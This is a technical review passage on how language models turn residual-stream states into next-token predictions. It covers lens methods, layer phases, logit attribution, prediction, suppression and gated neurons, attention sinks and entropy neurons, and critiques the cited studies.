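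None of this affects the logit lens, which has no learned parameters of its own, so its near-zero accuracy over most of the depth of Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 is a direct measurement. The uncertainty in the gap between the two lenses comes from the tuned lens, mainly in early layers.

### Three phases from the geometry of the lenses

Lombardo and colleagues use their lenses mainly to find where in the residual stream the predictive information lies. They write the matrix in each lens as the identity plus a correction matrix, Cₗ, then set aside the lens's offset and take the singular value decomposition of Cₗ. Its leading right singular vectors are the directions of the state that the correction acts on most strongly. They call the span of the first k the layer's "predictive readout subspace". They keep only the leading directions because an earlier paper by the same group found that a correction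 restricted to a few percent of the dimensions predicts about as well as an unrestricted one.

They then compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers through their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to k. The similarity score is the average cosine:

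similarity = (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

Two planes in three dimensions, for instance, always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero. If the planes meet at 60 degrees, the cosines are 1 and 0.5, and the similarity is 0.75. Identical subspaces score 1, perpendicular ones score 0, and unrelated ones score in between. If k is 15% of the number of dimensions, two random subspaces of a large space have an average similarity of about 0.33.

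In all eight models, the similarity between neighbouring layers rises at first, stays high through the middle of the network, and falls towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues divide the network into three phases, with one boundary where the rise levels off and another where the fall begins. Averaged over the models, the phases take up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth, with standard deviations of 7 to 12 percentage points. Varying k from 1% to 50% of the dimensions moved the boundaries only slightly.

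Lombardo and colleagues use other measurements to interpret the phases. The effective number of dimensions over which the states vary increases in the first phase and stays roughly level afterwards. They take this to mean that layers in the first phase add several candidate tokens in overlapping directions. In the middle phase, the updates spread over more dimensions than anywhere else while the tuned lens's accuracy keeps rising, which they interpret as competition among candidates already present. In the last phase, the updates concentrate on fewer directions in seven of the eight models, and their length grows sharply, by up to a factor of ten. MLP blocks contribute longer updates than attention blocks in this phase in both model families.

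Throughout the network, the updates are nearly perpendicular to the state they are added to, though least so in the last phase. How far a perpendicular update turns the state depends on the ratio of their lengths, so a longer state needs a longer update to turn by the same angle. Since the state also grows with depth, a tenfold increase in update length doesn't mean the last layers turn the state ten times as far.

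The phases grow at different rates as models get deeper. Each slope in the table is the number of layers a phase gains for every layer added to the model.

| Phase | Qwen2.5 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Hoisting Overriding | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Focal Convergence | 0.00 | 0.11 |

So a Qwen2.5 model with ten more layers would have about nine more in the middle phase and no extra layers in the last. The 21% is an average over shallow and deep models, and the last phase takes up a smaller share of a deeper network. These slopes come from a handful of models per family, but the fits within each family are close.

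### How much of the late phase could come from the method?

The boundary procedure assumes three phases. It splits the similarity curve at the middle layer, draws a straight line between the ends of each half, and places a boundary at the point on the curve farthest from that line. It would therefore find two boundaries in any arch-shaped curve. A parabola, which has no phases, would give boundaries at 25% and 75% of the depth. The measured boundaries, at 20% and 79%, indicate a top only slightly flatter than a parabola's. The scaling result is better evidence of distinct phases, because a curve that only stretched with the network would lengthen all three phases in proportion.

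A more serious concern is that the correction matrix Cₗ shrinks towards zero as the state approaches the form that the LM head reads, because less remains to correct. A nearly zero matrix still has leading singular directions, but training noise may determine them. The similarity score can't reveal this, because it ignores the size of the correction and so gives a negligible correction the same weight as a large one. Lombardo and colleagues present ignoring size as an advantage, since it separates changes of direction from changes of scale. Their optimizer, AdamW, may make the problem worse. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so even weak and noisy gradients move the parameters appreciably.

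Noise of this kind would make the subspaces of neighbouring layers look unrelated, so their similarity would fall towards its chance level, which is the pattern that marks the beginning of the last phase. The noise would also affect a roughly fixed number of layers before the output, whatever the model's depth, so the constant width of the phase doesn't rule out noise as the explanation. The low similarity in the early layers may also be partly noise, if the linear part of the lens does as little there in these models as it did in Sonnet 4.5.

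The accuracy figures limit how much noise can explain. In the last phase, the logit lens averages 0.30–0.50 and the tuned lens exceeds 0.56. The tuned lens is still improving the readout, so its correction is probably far from negligible until the last few layers. Noise could account for part of the fall in similarity and could shift the boundary by some layers. It couldn't produce the late rise in the logit lens's accuracy, the longer updates or the drop in the number of directions they use, because none of these depends on the correction's singular directions.

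Training each lens twice, on different data, would settle the question. If the two lenses for a layer had similar subspaces, the directions would be well determined, and the fall in similarity between neighbouring layers would reflect the model. Lombardo and colleagues instead report that training and validation losses agree. This shows that the lenses predict well on new text, but two lenses could predict equally well even if their corrections had different leading directions.

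Even when its directions are well determined, the "predictive readout subspace" may leave out much of the prediction in late layers. It contains the directions that need translation, because the correction acts on content that the LM head can't yet read, while content already in readable form passes through the identity. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes a related limit of the similarity score, which compares layers with one another and not with the unembedding matrix. A fall in the score shows that the directions are changing, but the evidence that they are turning towards the LM head comes from the logit lens.

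### States that decode to a different word

Counting how often a lens finds the final token does not distinguish a state that clearly decodes to another sensible word from one that decodes to nonsense. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues showed how much this count can miss in Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. They built prompts with one obvious next word that belongs to a single language. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). They applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and tracked the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent.

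In the 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers, the results fell into three stretches:

| Layers | Uncertainty of the lens's output | Leading word | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to uniform | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Starting in the middle layers, the LM head could decode a definite and relevant word, but in English instead of Chinese. Testing only for the final Chinese word would have found almost nothing before the last layers. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to map intermediate states to the final output, which would also have hidden the English stage.

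Token energy, the last column, measures how close a state lies to the unembedding vectors as a group. Wendler and colleagues average the squared cosine between the state and every unembedding vector, and divide by the average squared cosine between the unembedding vectors themselves:

E(h)² = (mean of cos²(h, wₜ) over all tokens t) / (mean of cos²(wₛ, wₜ) over all pairs of tokens)

A value of 100% means the state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token's own vector. The reported percentages are for E, so the rise from 20% to 30% means the squared cosines more than doubled.

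The middle layers' score of 20% is hard to interpret without knowing what a random state would score, because the definition compares states only with tokens. Wendler and colleagues report that a quarter of the principal components account for half of the variance of the unembedding vectors. If vectors with that spread had no common direction, a random state would score up to about 85%, and the middle layers would align with the vocabulary far less than chance. If the vectors had an average cosine of 0.05 with one another, a random state would score about 20%, the same as the middle layers. The rise in the final layers doesn't depend on this baseline.

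Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts that aren't tied to a language but lie closer to English tokens because of the training data, so the model doesn't translate into English and back. They attribute the late rise in token energy to the model discarding information that the next token doesn't need. Token energy can't confirm this because it is measured relative to the state's length, so it would also rise if the last layers removed nothing and added a long vector in the direction of the target word. The long late updates in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 suggest that such additions contribute to the rise.

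The result held for German, French and Russian and, in an initial test, for Mistral-7B. An exception was repeating a Chinese word, where the Chinese version rose alongside the English one. Gurnee and colleagues later saw a similar sequence in a single example from Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model. On a multilingual prompt, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the model's answer. *MicroLens* (2026) finds another kind of readable content that isn't the next token. When a chat model received a question with an instruction to reason step by step, the correct answer was already the top word in the residual stream before any reasoning appeared. This happened for 89–92% of questions that required only retrieval and 39–63% of those that required several steps.

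### The last layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues examined how the content of the state changes just before the output. Their Jacobian lens uses the matrix of derivatives of the late-layer state with respect to the state at layer l. They average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts to get Jₗ, and then apply the normal readout:

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

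The derivatives include effects on later positions, so the lens picks up both the next token and words the model may produce later. When Jₗ is the identity, the lens becomes the logit lens.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" across a range of layers, then switched in the last few layers to "edly", the rest of the word being copied. The same change appeared on ordinary text. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token was near zero over most of the first third of the model's depth, rose slowly until about 92% of the depth, and then jumped. At about the same depth, the readouts stopped persisting from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues call these last layers "motor" layers because their content drives the immediate output.

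The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all agree in these layers. Some agreement is inevitable, since all three approach the model's own readout at the end of the network, but the experiment shows that they still disagree well past the middle. The boundary at 92 is approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled only 25 layers, which they say makes the transition look sharper than it is, and the transition was more gradual in some models.

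They also found that leaving the last block out of the derivatives gave slightly cleaner readouts. One possible explanation they suggest is that this block mainly calibrates next-token probabilities and adds little meaning.

### Where models and tokens differ

The late stretch begins at about 79% of the depth on average in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, at 88% in Llama-2 70B and at 92% in Sonnet 4.5. The three studies use different criteria, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but they fit the finding that the last phase takes up about the same number of layers as networks get deeper. Wendler and colleagues describe the Chinese word's probability as spiking over the last five layers in all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

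Models also differ in how well the plain logit lens works before that. In GPT-2 it gave sensible guesses over much of the network, but in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 it finds the final token at no more than 10% of positions until the last phase. *MicroLens* reports that the Jacobian lens reads answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found no such advantage when it looked for the hidden intermediate values of addition problems in DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. Both lenses found the values at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within two percentage points of each other.

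The kind of token matters at least as much. Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which the model's final choice first reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" reached the top around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. This is partly because the lens favors frequent tokens in early layers. If it ranks "the" first by default, it will be right from the first layer whenever "the" is the final choice, even if the model hasn't computed anything. They found the same order when they instead recorded the last time the token entered the top ranks. This excludes early guesses that the model drops and later returns to, but not a default that later layers leave in place.

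Default guesses can't explain the results for facts as easily, since names and places are rarely among the most frequent tokens. One-token answers became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3 8B. When a correct answer had several tokens, the first became the top prediction at about layer 25 in both models, and the later ones did so earlier. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens averaged layers 27, 20 and 12. For example, "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. When the answer was incorrect, the first token of a longer name took no more layers than a one-token answer, so longer names don't require extra depth in general.

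For tasks with fixed answer options, Gupta and colleagues also used a test that doesn't rely on a lens. They took the model's state at one layer while it processed a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at a late one. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2 7B, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama-3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late because "neutral", which wasn't one of the options, stayed among the top candidates.

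## Which components write the prediction into the final state?

Because the final state is a sum of component outputs, researchers can multiply each output by the unembedding matrix separately and see which tokens' logits it raises. They call this direct logit attribution.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The split can go down to single heads and neurons. The one obstacle is the final normalization's divisor σ, the root mean square of the whole final state. Direct logit attribution takes σ from the model's actual run and holds it fixed. The contribution of component c to the logit of token v is then

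contribution(c, v) = (γ ⊙ wᵥ) · c / σ

To explain why the model prefers token A to token B, one replaces wᵥ with w_A − w_B.

For example, take the three-token vocabulary from before, with A = (2, 1), B = (2, −1) and C = (−4, 0), and add an RMSNorm whose learned weights are all 1. Suppose the embedding is (1, −2), an attention block adds (2, 4) and an MLP block then adds (4, −1). The final state is (7, 1), and σ = √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5.

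| Component | Vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Attention block | (2, 4) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| MLP block | (4, −1) | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Final state | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The MLP block supplies almost half of A's logit, but it adds more to B's. It raises both logits relative to C's, and only the attention block puts A ahead of B.

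### Where direct attribution misleads

Holding σ fixed is a simplification, because removing a component also changes σ. In the table, where σ stays at 5, removing the MLP block raises A's lead over B from 0.4 to 0.8. But the state without that block would be (3, 2), which would lower σ to about 2.55 and raise the lead to 1.57. A would then be 4.8 times as likely as B, rather than 2.2 times. Some neurons, known as entropy neurons, seem to affect the probabilities mainly by changing σ.

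The table can also mislead when one component erases another's output. If an early head adds (2, 4) and a later block adds (−2, −4), the two cancel and the final state contains nothing from either. The table will still list contributions of 1.6 and −1.6 to A's logit, as if one component promoted A and the other suppressed it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove the output of earlier heads.

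Partial erasure also occurs in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) approximated each MLP block's output as a weighted sum of the state entering the layer, the outputs of the layer's heads, and a fixed offset. In layer 9 (counting from 0), ten of the twelve heads had negative weights. The most negative weight was −0.64, so the MLP block cancelled nearly two thirds of that head's output. Direct attribution would credit the head with its full output and show the cancellation as a contribution of the MLP block. The approximation was fairly close, since replacing the real MLP outputs with the fitted ones gave predictions with a KL divergence of 0.21 from the original ones. But the weights come from questions about capital cities, and other text might give different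 ones.

Direct attribution also ignores indirect effects, in which a component supplies information that a later one uses to write the prediction. If a head writes a country's name into the stream and a later MLP block uses it to produce the capital, direct attribution credits the MLP block for the capital but doesn't credit the head for supplying the country.

### How one MLP neuron acts on the logits

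An MLP neuron adds its fixed output vector, w_out, multiplied by its activation z. With W′ for the folded and centred unembedding matrix, the neuron's direct effect is

change in logits = z × (W′ w_out) / σ

W′ w_out contains one number per vocabulary token and is the same for every text. The text only determines how strongly the neuron applies these numbers and, in some models, whether it adds or subtracts them.

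In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues introduced this way of reading MLP blocks. They split a block's update into its neurons' contributions and found that many of these raise the logits of tokens that share a recognizable theme.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an automatic classification in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. It relies on two statistics of the pattern W′ w_out. If x is a token's entry, μ the average entry and s the standard deviation, then

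skew = average of ((x − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / s)⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means that a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether it promotes or suppresses them. A neuron with high kurtosis is a prediction neuron if its skew is positive and a suppression neuron if its skew is negative.

Suppose a neuron raises the logits of 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Its skew is about 9.8 and its kurtosis about 98. If it lowers the same 100 tokens instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes −9.8. A neuron that raises 100 tokens and lowers 100 others equally has zero skew, so it belongs to neither class, although it may affect the prediction just as much.

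The classification uses only the weights. It doesn't show how often a neuron is active or whether a later block cancels its output, so counting neurons is only a rough guide to what a layer does.

### Prediction and suppression neurons by depth

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies this classification to 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the network, and their share of each layer peaks at roughly 85% of the depth. In the last 10%, that share falls while suppression neurons increase sharply and eventually outnumber prediction neurons.

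The rise in prediction neurons coincides with the steepest fall in the KL divergence between the logit lens and the model's final output. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its logit lens approaches the final output more slowly. In the best Phi models, the two kinds of neuron reach nearly 15% and 25% of the neurons in a layer, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. The models also differ in training data and in other ways, so these correlations between them don't show that more prediction neurons cause faster convergence.

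Lad and colleagues also tested whether prediction and suppression neurons carry information about the next token. They gave models 24 tokens of context and trained linear classifiers on the activations of 32 of these neurons, individually or in groups, to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's top prediction, and groups of prediction neurons did better. This comparison favors the classifiers, because they only had to answer a yes-or-no question, while the model had to choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

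When a neuron that lowers the logits of "-ing" words is active, that is a good sign that an "-ing" word is coming. This is because suppression neurons tend to be active when a token from their set is plausible but not certain, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had noticed.

### The four-stage hypothesis

Lad and colleagues combine these counts with other measurements into a hypothesis about how the whole network divides its work:

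| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Linear classifiers recover word meaning best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the logit lens becomes more certain |
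| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that are no longer needed | Suppression neurons increase and MLP outputs grow longer |

For the second stage, they trained classifiers to judge whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked around the middle of the network and declined after that. At the peak, the logit lens distribution still barely favored any word, so the state contained the meaning before the LM head could use it to choose a word.

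The last two stages concern the LM head directly. Lad and colleagues found that the length of the MLP blocks' outputs grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 16 models. This length measures how much a block adds to the state, but not whether it cancels anything already there. They also ran some layers twice in a row, five neighbouring layers at a time. Repeating layers in the second half of the network made the model's output more certain. Repeating layers at about 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark results, which Lad and colleagues attribute to sharper predictions.

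The repetition experiment supports the idea that the late layers together sharpen the output. It can't show which neurons are responsible, because it doubles the effects of prediction neurons, suppression neurons and attention heads. Switching off only the suppression neurons would be a more direct test. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, and several stages may occur in the same layer. The 2025 conference version of the paper also calls the scheme a hypothesis.

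### Gated neurons

The neuron counts are harder to interpret in Llama and Qwen, because their MLP blocks use gated neurons. Gating is now common, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined what it changes. A gated neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and computes its activation from the normalized state x as

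z = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The second factor, w_in · x, can have either sign. If w_gate · x is 3, for example, the activation is about 5.7 when w_in · x is 2 and −5.7 when w_in · x is −2. The same neuron can therefore raise the logits of a set of tokens in one context and lower them in another.

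This makes the labels "prediction" and "suppression" arbitrary in gated models. As Gerstner and Schütze note, reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, but it reverses the skew of its pattern, which turns a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron. Random initialization normally makes both versions equally likely, and training treats them the same way. So if many neurons in a layer have skewed patterns, about half should get each label, regardless of what they do. A surplus of suppression neurons is therefore meaningful mainly in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, whose neurons aren't gated and have activations that are never more than slightly negative.

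Gerstner and Schütze's own measure avoids this problem. They compute the cosine between w_in and w_out, which doesn't change when both vectors switch sign. If it is clearly positive, the neuron detects a direction in the state and adds more of it, which they call enrichment. If it is clearly negative, the neuron subtracts some of what it has detected, which they call depletion. (A slightly negative value of w_gate · x makes Swish slightly negative and reverses the effect, though it stays weak.)

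In all 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze measured, which came from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and had up to 9 billion parameters, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. They suggest that depletion neurons may perform residual sharpening. Their result supports one part of that hypothesis in newer models, namely that late MLP blocks tend to subtract what is already in the state. It doesn't establish that the subtraction lowers the logits of particular tokens, since the direction that a depletion neuron removes need not correspond to any token.

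### Neurons in looped models

Looped models, which apply the same layers several times before producing a token, offer a different check. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) plotted the share of prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and in ordinary ones. The patterns were broadly similar, although a neuron's label depends only on its weights and so stays the same on every pass.

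Some looped models have a coda, a few extra layers that run only once, after the last pass. Most of the prediction and suppression neurons in these models are in the coda. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that runs 24 layers four times, has no coda, so these neurons are in the repeated layers.

Ouro's states therefore become unreadable and then readable again within each pass. Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens at every step and scored the resulting answers to multiple-choice questions. In the later passes, accuracy fell in the first layers and recovered towards the end. They interpret the drop as the early layers converting the state out of the form the LM head reads, so that the next pass can keep working on it.

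The pattern holds across designs only in the position of these neurons, which are close to where the LM head reads the state. Retrofitted Llama, one of the looped models, has gated neurons, so the balance between the two labels is as hard to interpret there as in ordinary Llama models.

### Attention heads that copy, and heads that suppress copying

Attention heads can also write directly to the output. Let W_OV be a head's learned linear map and x the state at a position it attends to. Ignoring that position's normalization and learned weights, the effect on the logits is

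change in logits = attention weight × (W′ W_OV x) / σ

In a copying head, this product is large for the token at the attended position. If the head attends to "France", it raises the logit of "France". An induction head is a copying head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the model can continue a repeated phrase.

Lv and colleagues studied how copying contributes to a factual answer in GPT-2 small, using 225 prompts made from 15 countries and 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". To measure a head's influence, they replaced its output at the last position with its average over all the prompts and recorded how much the capital's logit fell. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, had the largest positive effect. Both attended mainly to the country's name, and the more they attended to it, the further their output extended along the country's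 unembedding vector, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

So these heads mainly copied the country, not the answer. The head in layer 9 also did part of the lookup. When Lv and colleagues applied its matrix to a country's embedding, some capitals appeared among the top tokens. According to the logit lens, the capital overtook the country only after the MLP block in layer 10 had added its output.

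Decoded on its own, that MLP output gave both words a probability of almost zero. It was nearly perpendicular to their unembedding vectors, with cosines of 0.048 for the country and 0.034 for the capital. Lv and colleagues attribute the switch to a small push from the country's direction towards the capital's. They projected the MLP's output onto the plane of the two unembedding vectors and measured its cosine with the difference between those vectors. The result was only 0.361, but the same measurement gave 0.946 for the fixed offset from their approximation of the MLP.

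If the offset is the same for every prompt, as their formula implies, it can't explain why the model predicts Paris for one prompt and Rome for another. It can raise the logits of capitals relative to those of countries, but the rest of the state, including what the heads wrote, must determine which capital is predicted. Decoding a block's output by itself compares the capital and the country with the whole vocabulary, not just with each other. Direct attribution to the difference between their logits would measure how much the block favors one over the other.

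Other heads work against copying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When the state already favours a token that occurred earlier in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. This prevents the model from repeating a word just because it appeared recently.

A head that suppresses copied tokens also makes experiments on copying heads harder to interpret. If a researcher removes a copying head, the state favours the copied token less, so the suppressing head suppresses it less. The token's logit then falls by less than the copying head's direct contribution, and the copying head looks less important than it is.

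### Why late layers both sharpen and blunt predictions

Lad and colleagues found that the output generally becomes more certain towards the end of the network. Lv and colleagues found the opposite on their factual prompts in GPT-2 small, where the logit lens gave the correct capital a much lower probability after the last two layers than before them.

Lv and colleagues identified two ways the final layer lowers the probability of the correct answer. Most of its heads attend to the first position of the text and copy frequent tokens from it, such as "and", "a" and the full stop. The MLP block adds an offset that points away from the correct answer and towards the average of the token vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs. When they blocked attention to the first position and subtracted the offset, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%, about a sixfold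 increase in the odds.

Part of this fall may come from bias in the logit lens, which leaves out what the last layer adds on average. The intervention doesn't have this weakness, because it changes the model's actual output, and it shows that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of these answers. Lv and colleagues report the same mechanism in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B. They call it universal, which is a strong claim given that they tested a few models on two kinds of factual question.

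It's also unclear whether the model would do better without this step. "The capital of France is" has many reasonable continuations, and GPT-2 tended to continue such prompts with safe words like "not". When the prompt began with worked examples, which showed that a city name should follow, the fall in the last layer was fairly small. All the prompts also had a known correct answer, and undoing the step might raise the model's confidence in wrong answers just as much. Measuring the loss on ordinary text with and without the intervention would show whether the step helps overall.

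Lv and colleagues explain this by the high training loss that a confident wrong answer produces. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Suppose there are two candidates, and the state before the last layer gives one of them 90%. If that candidate is right only 60% of the time in such contexts, lowering its probability to 60% cuts the average loss from 0.98 to 0.67 nats. If it is right 99% of the time, raising its probability to 99% cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.06. Training therefore favors late layers that blunt the prediction in the first case and sharpen it in the second.

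Suppression neurons can either sharpen or blunt a prediction. If three candidates have probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, lowering the logits of the two weaker ones by 1 raises the leader to 92%, while lowering the leader's logit by 1 reduces it to 60%. A neuron's pattern over the vocabulary is fixed, so its effect depends on the context. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of "-ing" words sharpens the prediction when another word leads, but blunts it when an "-ing" word leads.

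This also explains how both findings can be correct. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of varied text, and a network's predictions can become more certain on average even if its last layer makes them less certain for some prompts, such as one about the capital of France.

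## What does the LM head barely read, and does it affect the prediction?

The LM head amplifies some directions of the final state far less than others. Researchers usually define the bottom band as the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values, which is 256 of 5,120 in Llama-2 13B. A vector in this band moves the logits only a little, but that doesn't necessarily mean the band is unrelated to the output.

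A component in the bottom band can still affect the prediction in three ways. Attention and MLP blocks read the residual stream through their own matrices, which may respond strongly to directions that the LM head barely reads. The component also makes the state longer, so the final normalization shrinks everything else. Finally, it may shift the logits of two close candidates enough to change which one is predicted.

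### Attention sinks

Cancedda suspected that models keep long-range information in the bottom band, where it would interfere least with the next token. The weights of the Llama-2 models fit this idea, because the output matrices of some attention heads and MLP blocks write mostly into the band. To find out whether later layers use what these components write, Cancedda sorted the singular directions into twenty bands of equal size and built filters that keep only the first k bands:

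filtered state = Vₖ Vₖᵀ h

The columns of Vₖ are the singular directions in those bands. With k = 19, the filter removes only the bottom band. Cancedda applied the filters after one layer at a time in Llama-2 13B, let the remaining layers run as usual, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. The control filters removed the same number of directions from a random basis.

Later layers use the band, since removing it in the early layers raised the loss a lot. When Cancedda filtered only the output of the MLP block in layer 3 (counting from 0), the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through.

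The explanation involves attention sinks, which are tokens that heads attend to when no earlier token is relevant. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even then. Models learn to direct this unused attention to a token from which copying does little harm, usually the marker that opens the text. In Llama-2 13B, the MLP block in layer 3 adds a very long vector to the state at the first position, and this vector lies almost entirely in the bottom band. Heads then use that position as a sink.

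The vector stays in the state until the last few layers, where MLP blocks and attention heads erase it and write a prediction of how a text is likely to begin. If the vector remained, the final normalization would divide the state by its great length, and the logits at that position would be nearly equal.

A filter deletes the sink vector along with anything else in the band. To separate their effects, Cancedda swapped the filtered part of a state with the same part of a state from another prompt, at the same layer and position. The first position has the same state in every prompt, so the swap leaves the sink intact, while all other positions receive content from the wrong text. With the swap, the loss no longer dropped sharply when the filter spared the last 5%. When Cancedda filtered only the first position, the sharp drop returned. Cancedda concluded that the band's main function is to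 support attention sinks.

The model depends less on other parts of the spectrum. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the bottom band, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Without working attention sinks, the model often produced repetitive text, perhaps because heads that can't discard attention copy too much from earlier tokens.

Some other tokens also attract attention from many later positions, and from about layer 13 onward their states contain an unusually large bottom-band component. But these states are nearly perpendicular to the first position's state, so Cancedda left open whether these tokens act as additional sinks.

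### Entropy neurons

The last MLP block of GPT-2 contains a few neurons with unusually long output vectors that hardly change the logits. Weight decay would probably have shrunk these vectors during training if they were useless. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues named them entropy neurons because increasing their activation changes the output's entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do this.

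In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the folded and centred unembedding matrix fall almost to zero at around the 755th of 768 directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after that point. Their output therefore has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it increases the state's norm, so the final normalization scales down the rest of the state.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2.5, 1.5 and −4 after the final normalization, which gives them probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0.1%. If a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the state and about 1.7 times as long, in a direction that the LM head doesn't read, the state's length doubles. The normalization then halves the logits to 1.25, 0.75 and −2, and the probabilities become 61%, 37% and 2%. The tokens stay in the same order, but their probabilities are closer together.

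Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activation and measuring how much the loss changed. They did this once with the normalization working as usual, which gives the neuron's total effect, and once with the divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits:

share of the effect through the normalization = 1 − direct effect / total effect

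The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One possible reason for this difference is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some entries to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, particularly for the last ten or so directions. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions that the LM head hardly reads.

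The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is active when the model continues a repeated passage. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. The output's entropy fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions. So the neuron normally makes the model less confident that the repetition will continue. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a much larger loss when it is confidently wrong. The same trade-off could explain why GPT-2's last layer lowers the probability of correct capitals.

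When Stolfo and colleagues capped two other entropy neurons in the same way, the entropy rose slightly, which suggests that these neurons sharpen the distribution rather than flatten it. A neuron can do this by writing a vector that cancels part of the state's existing component in the unread directions, which makes the state shorter and the prediction sharper.

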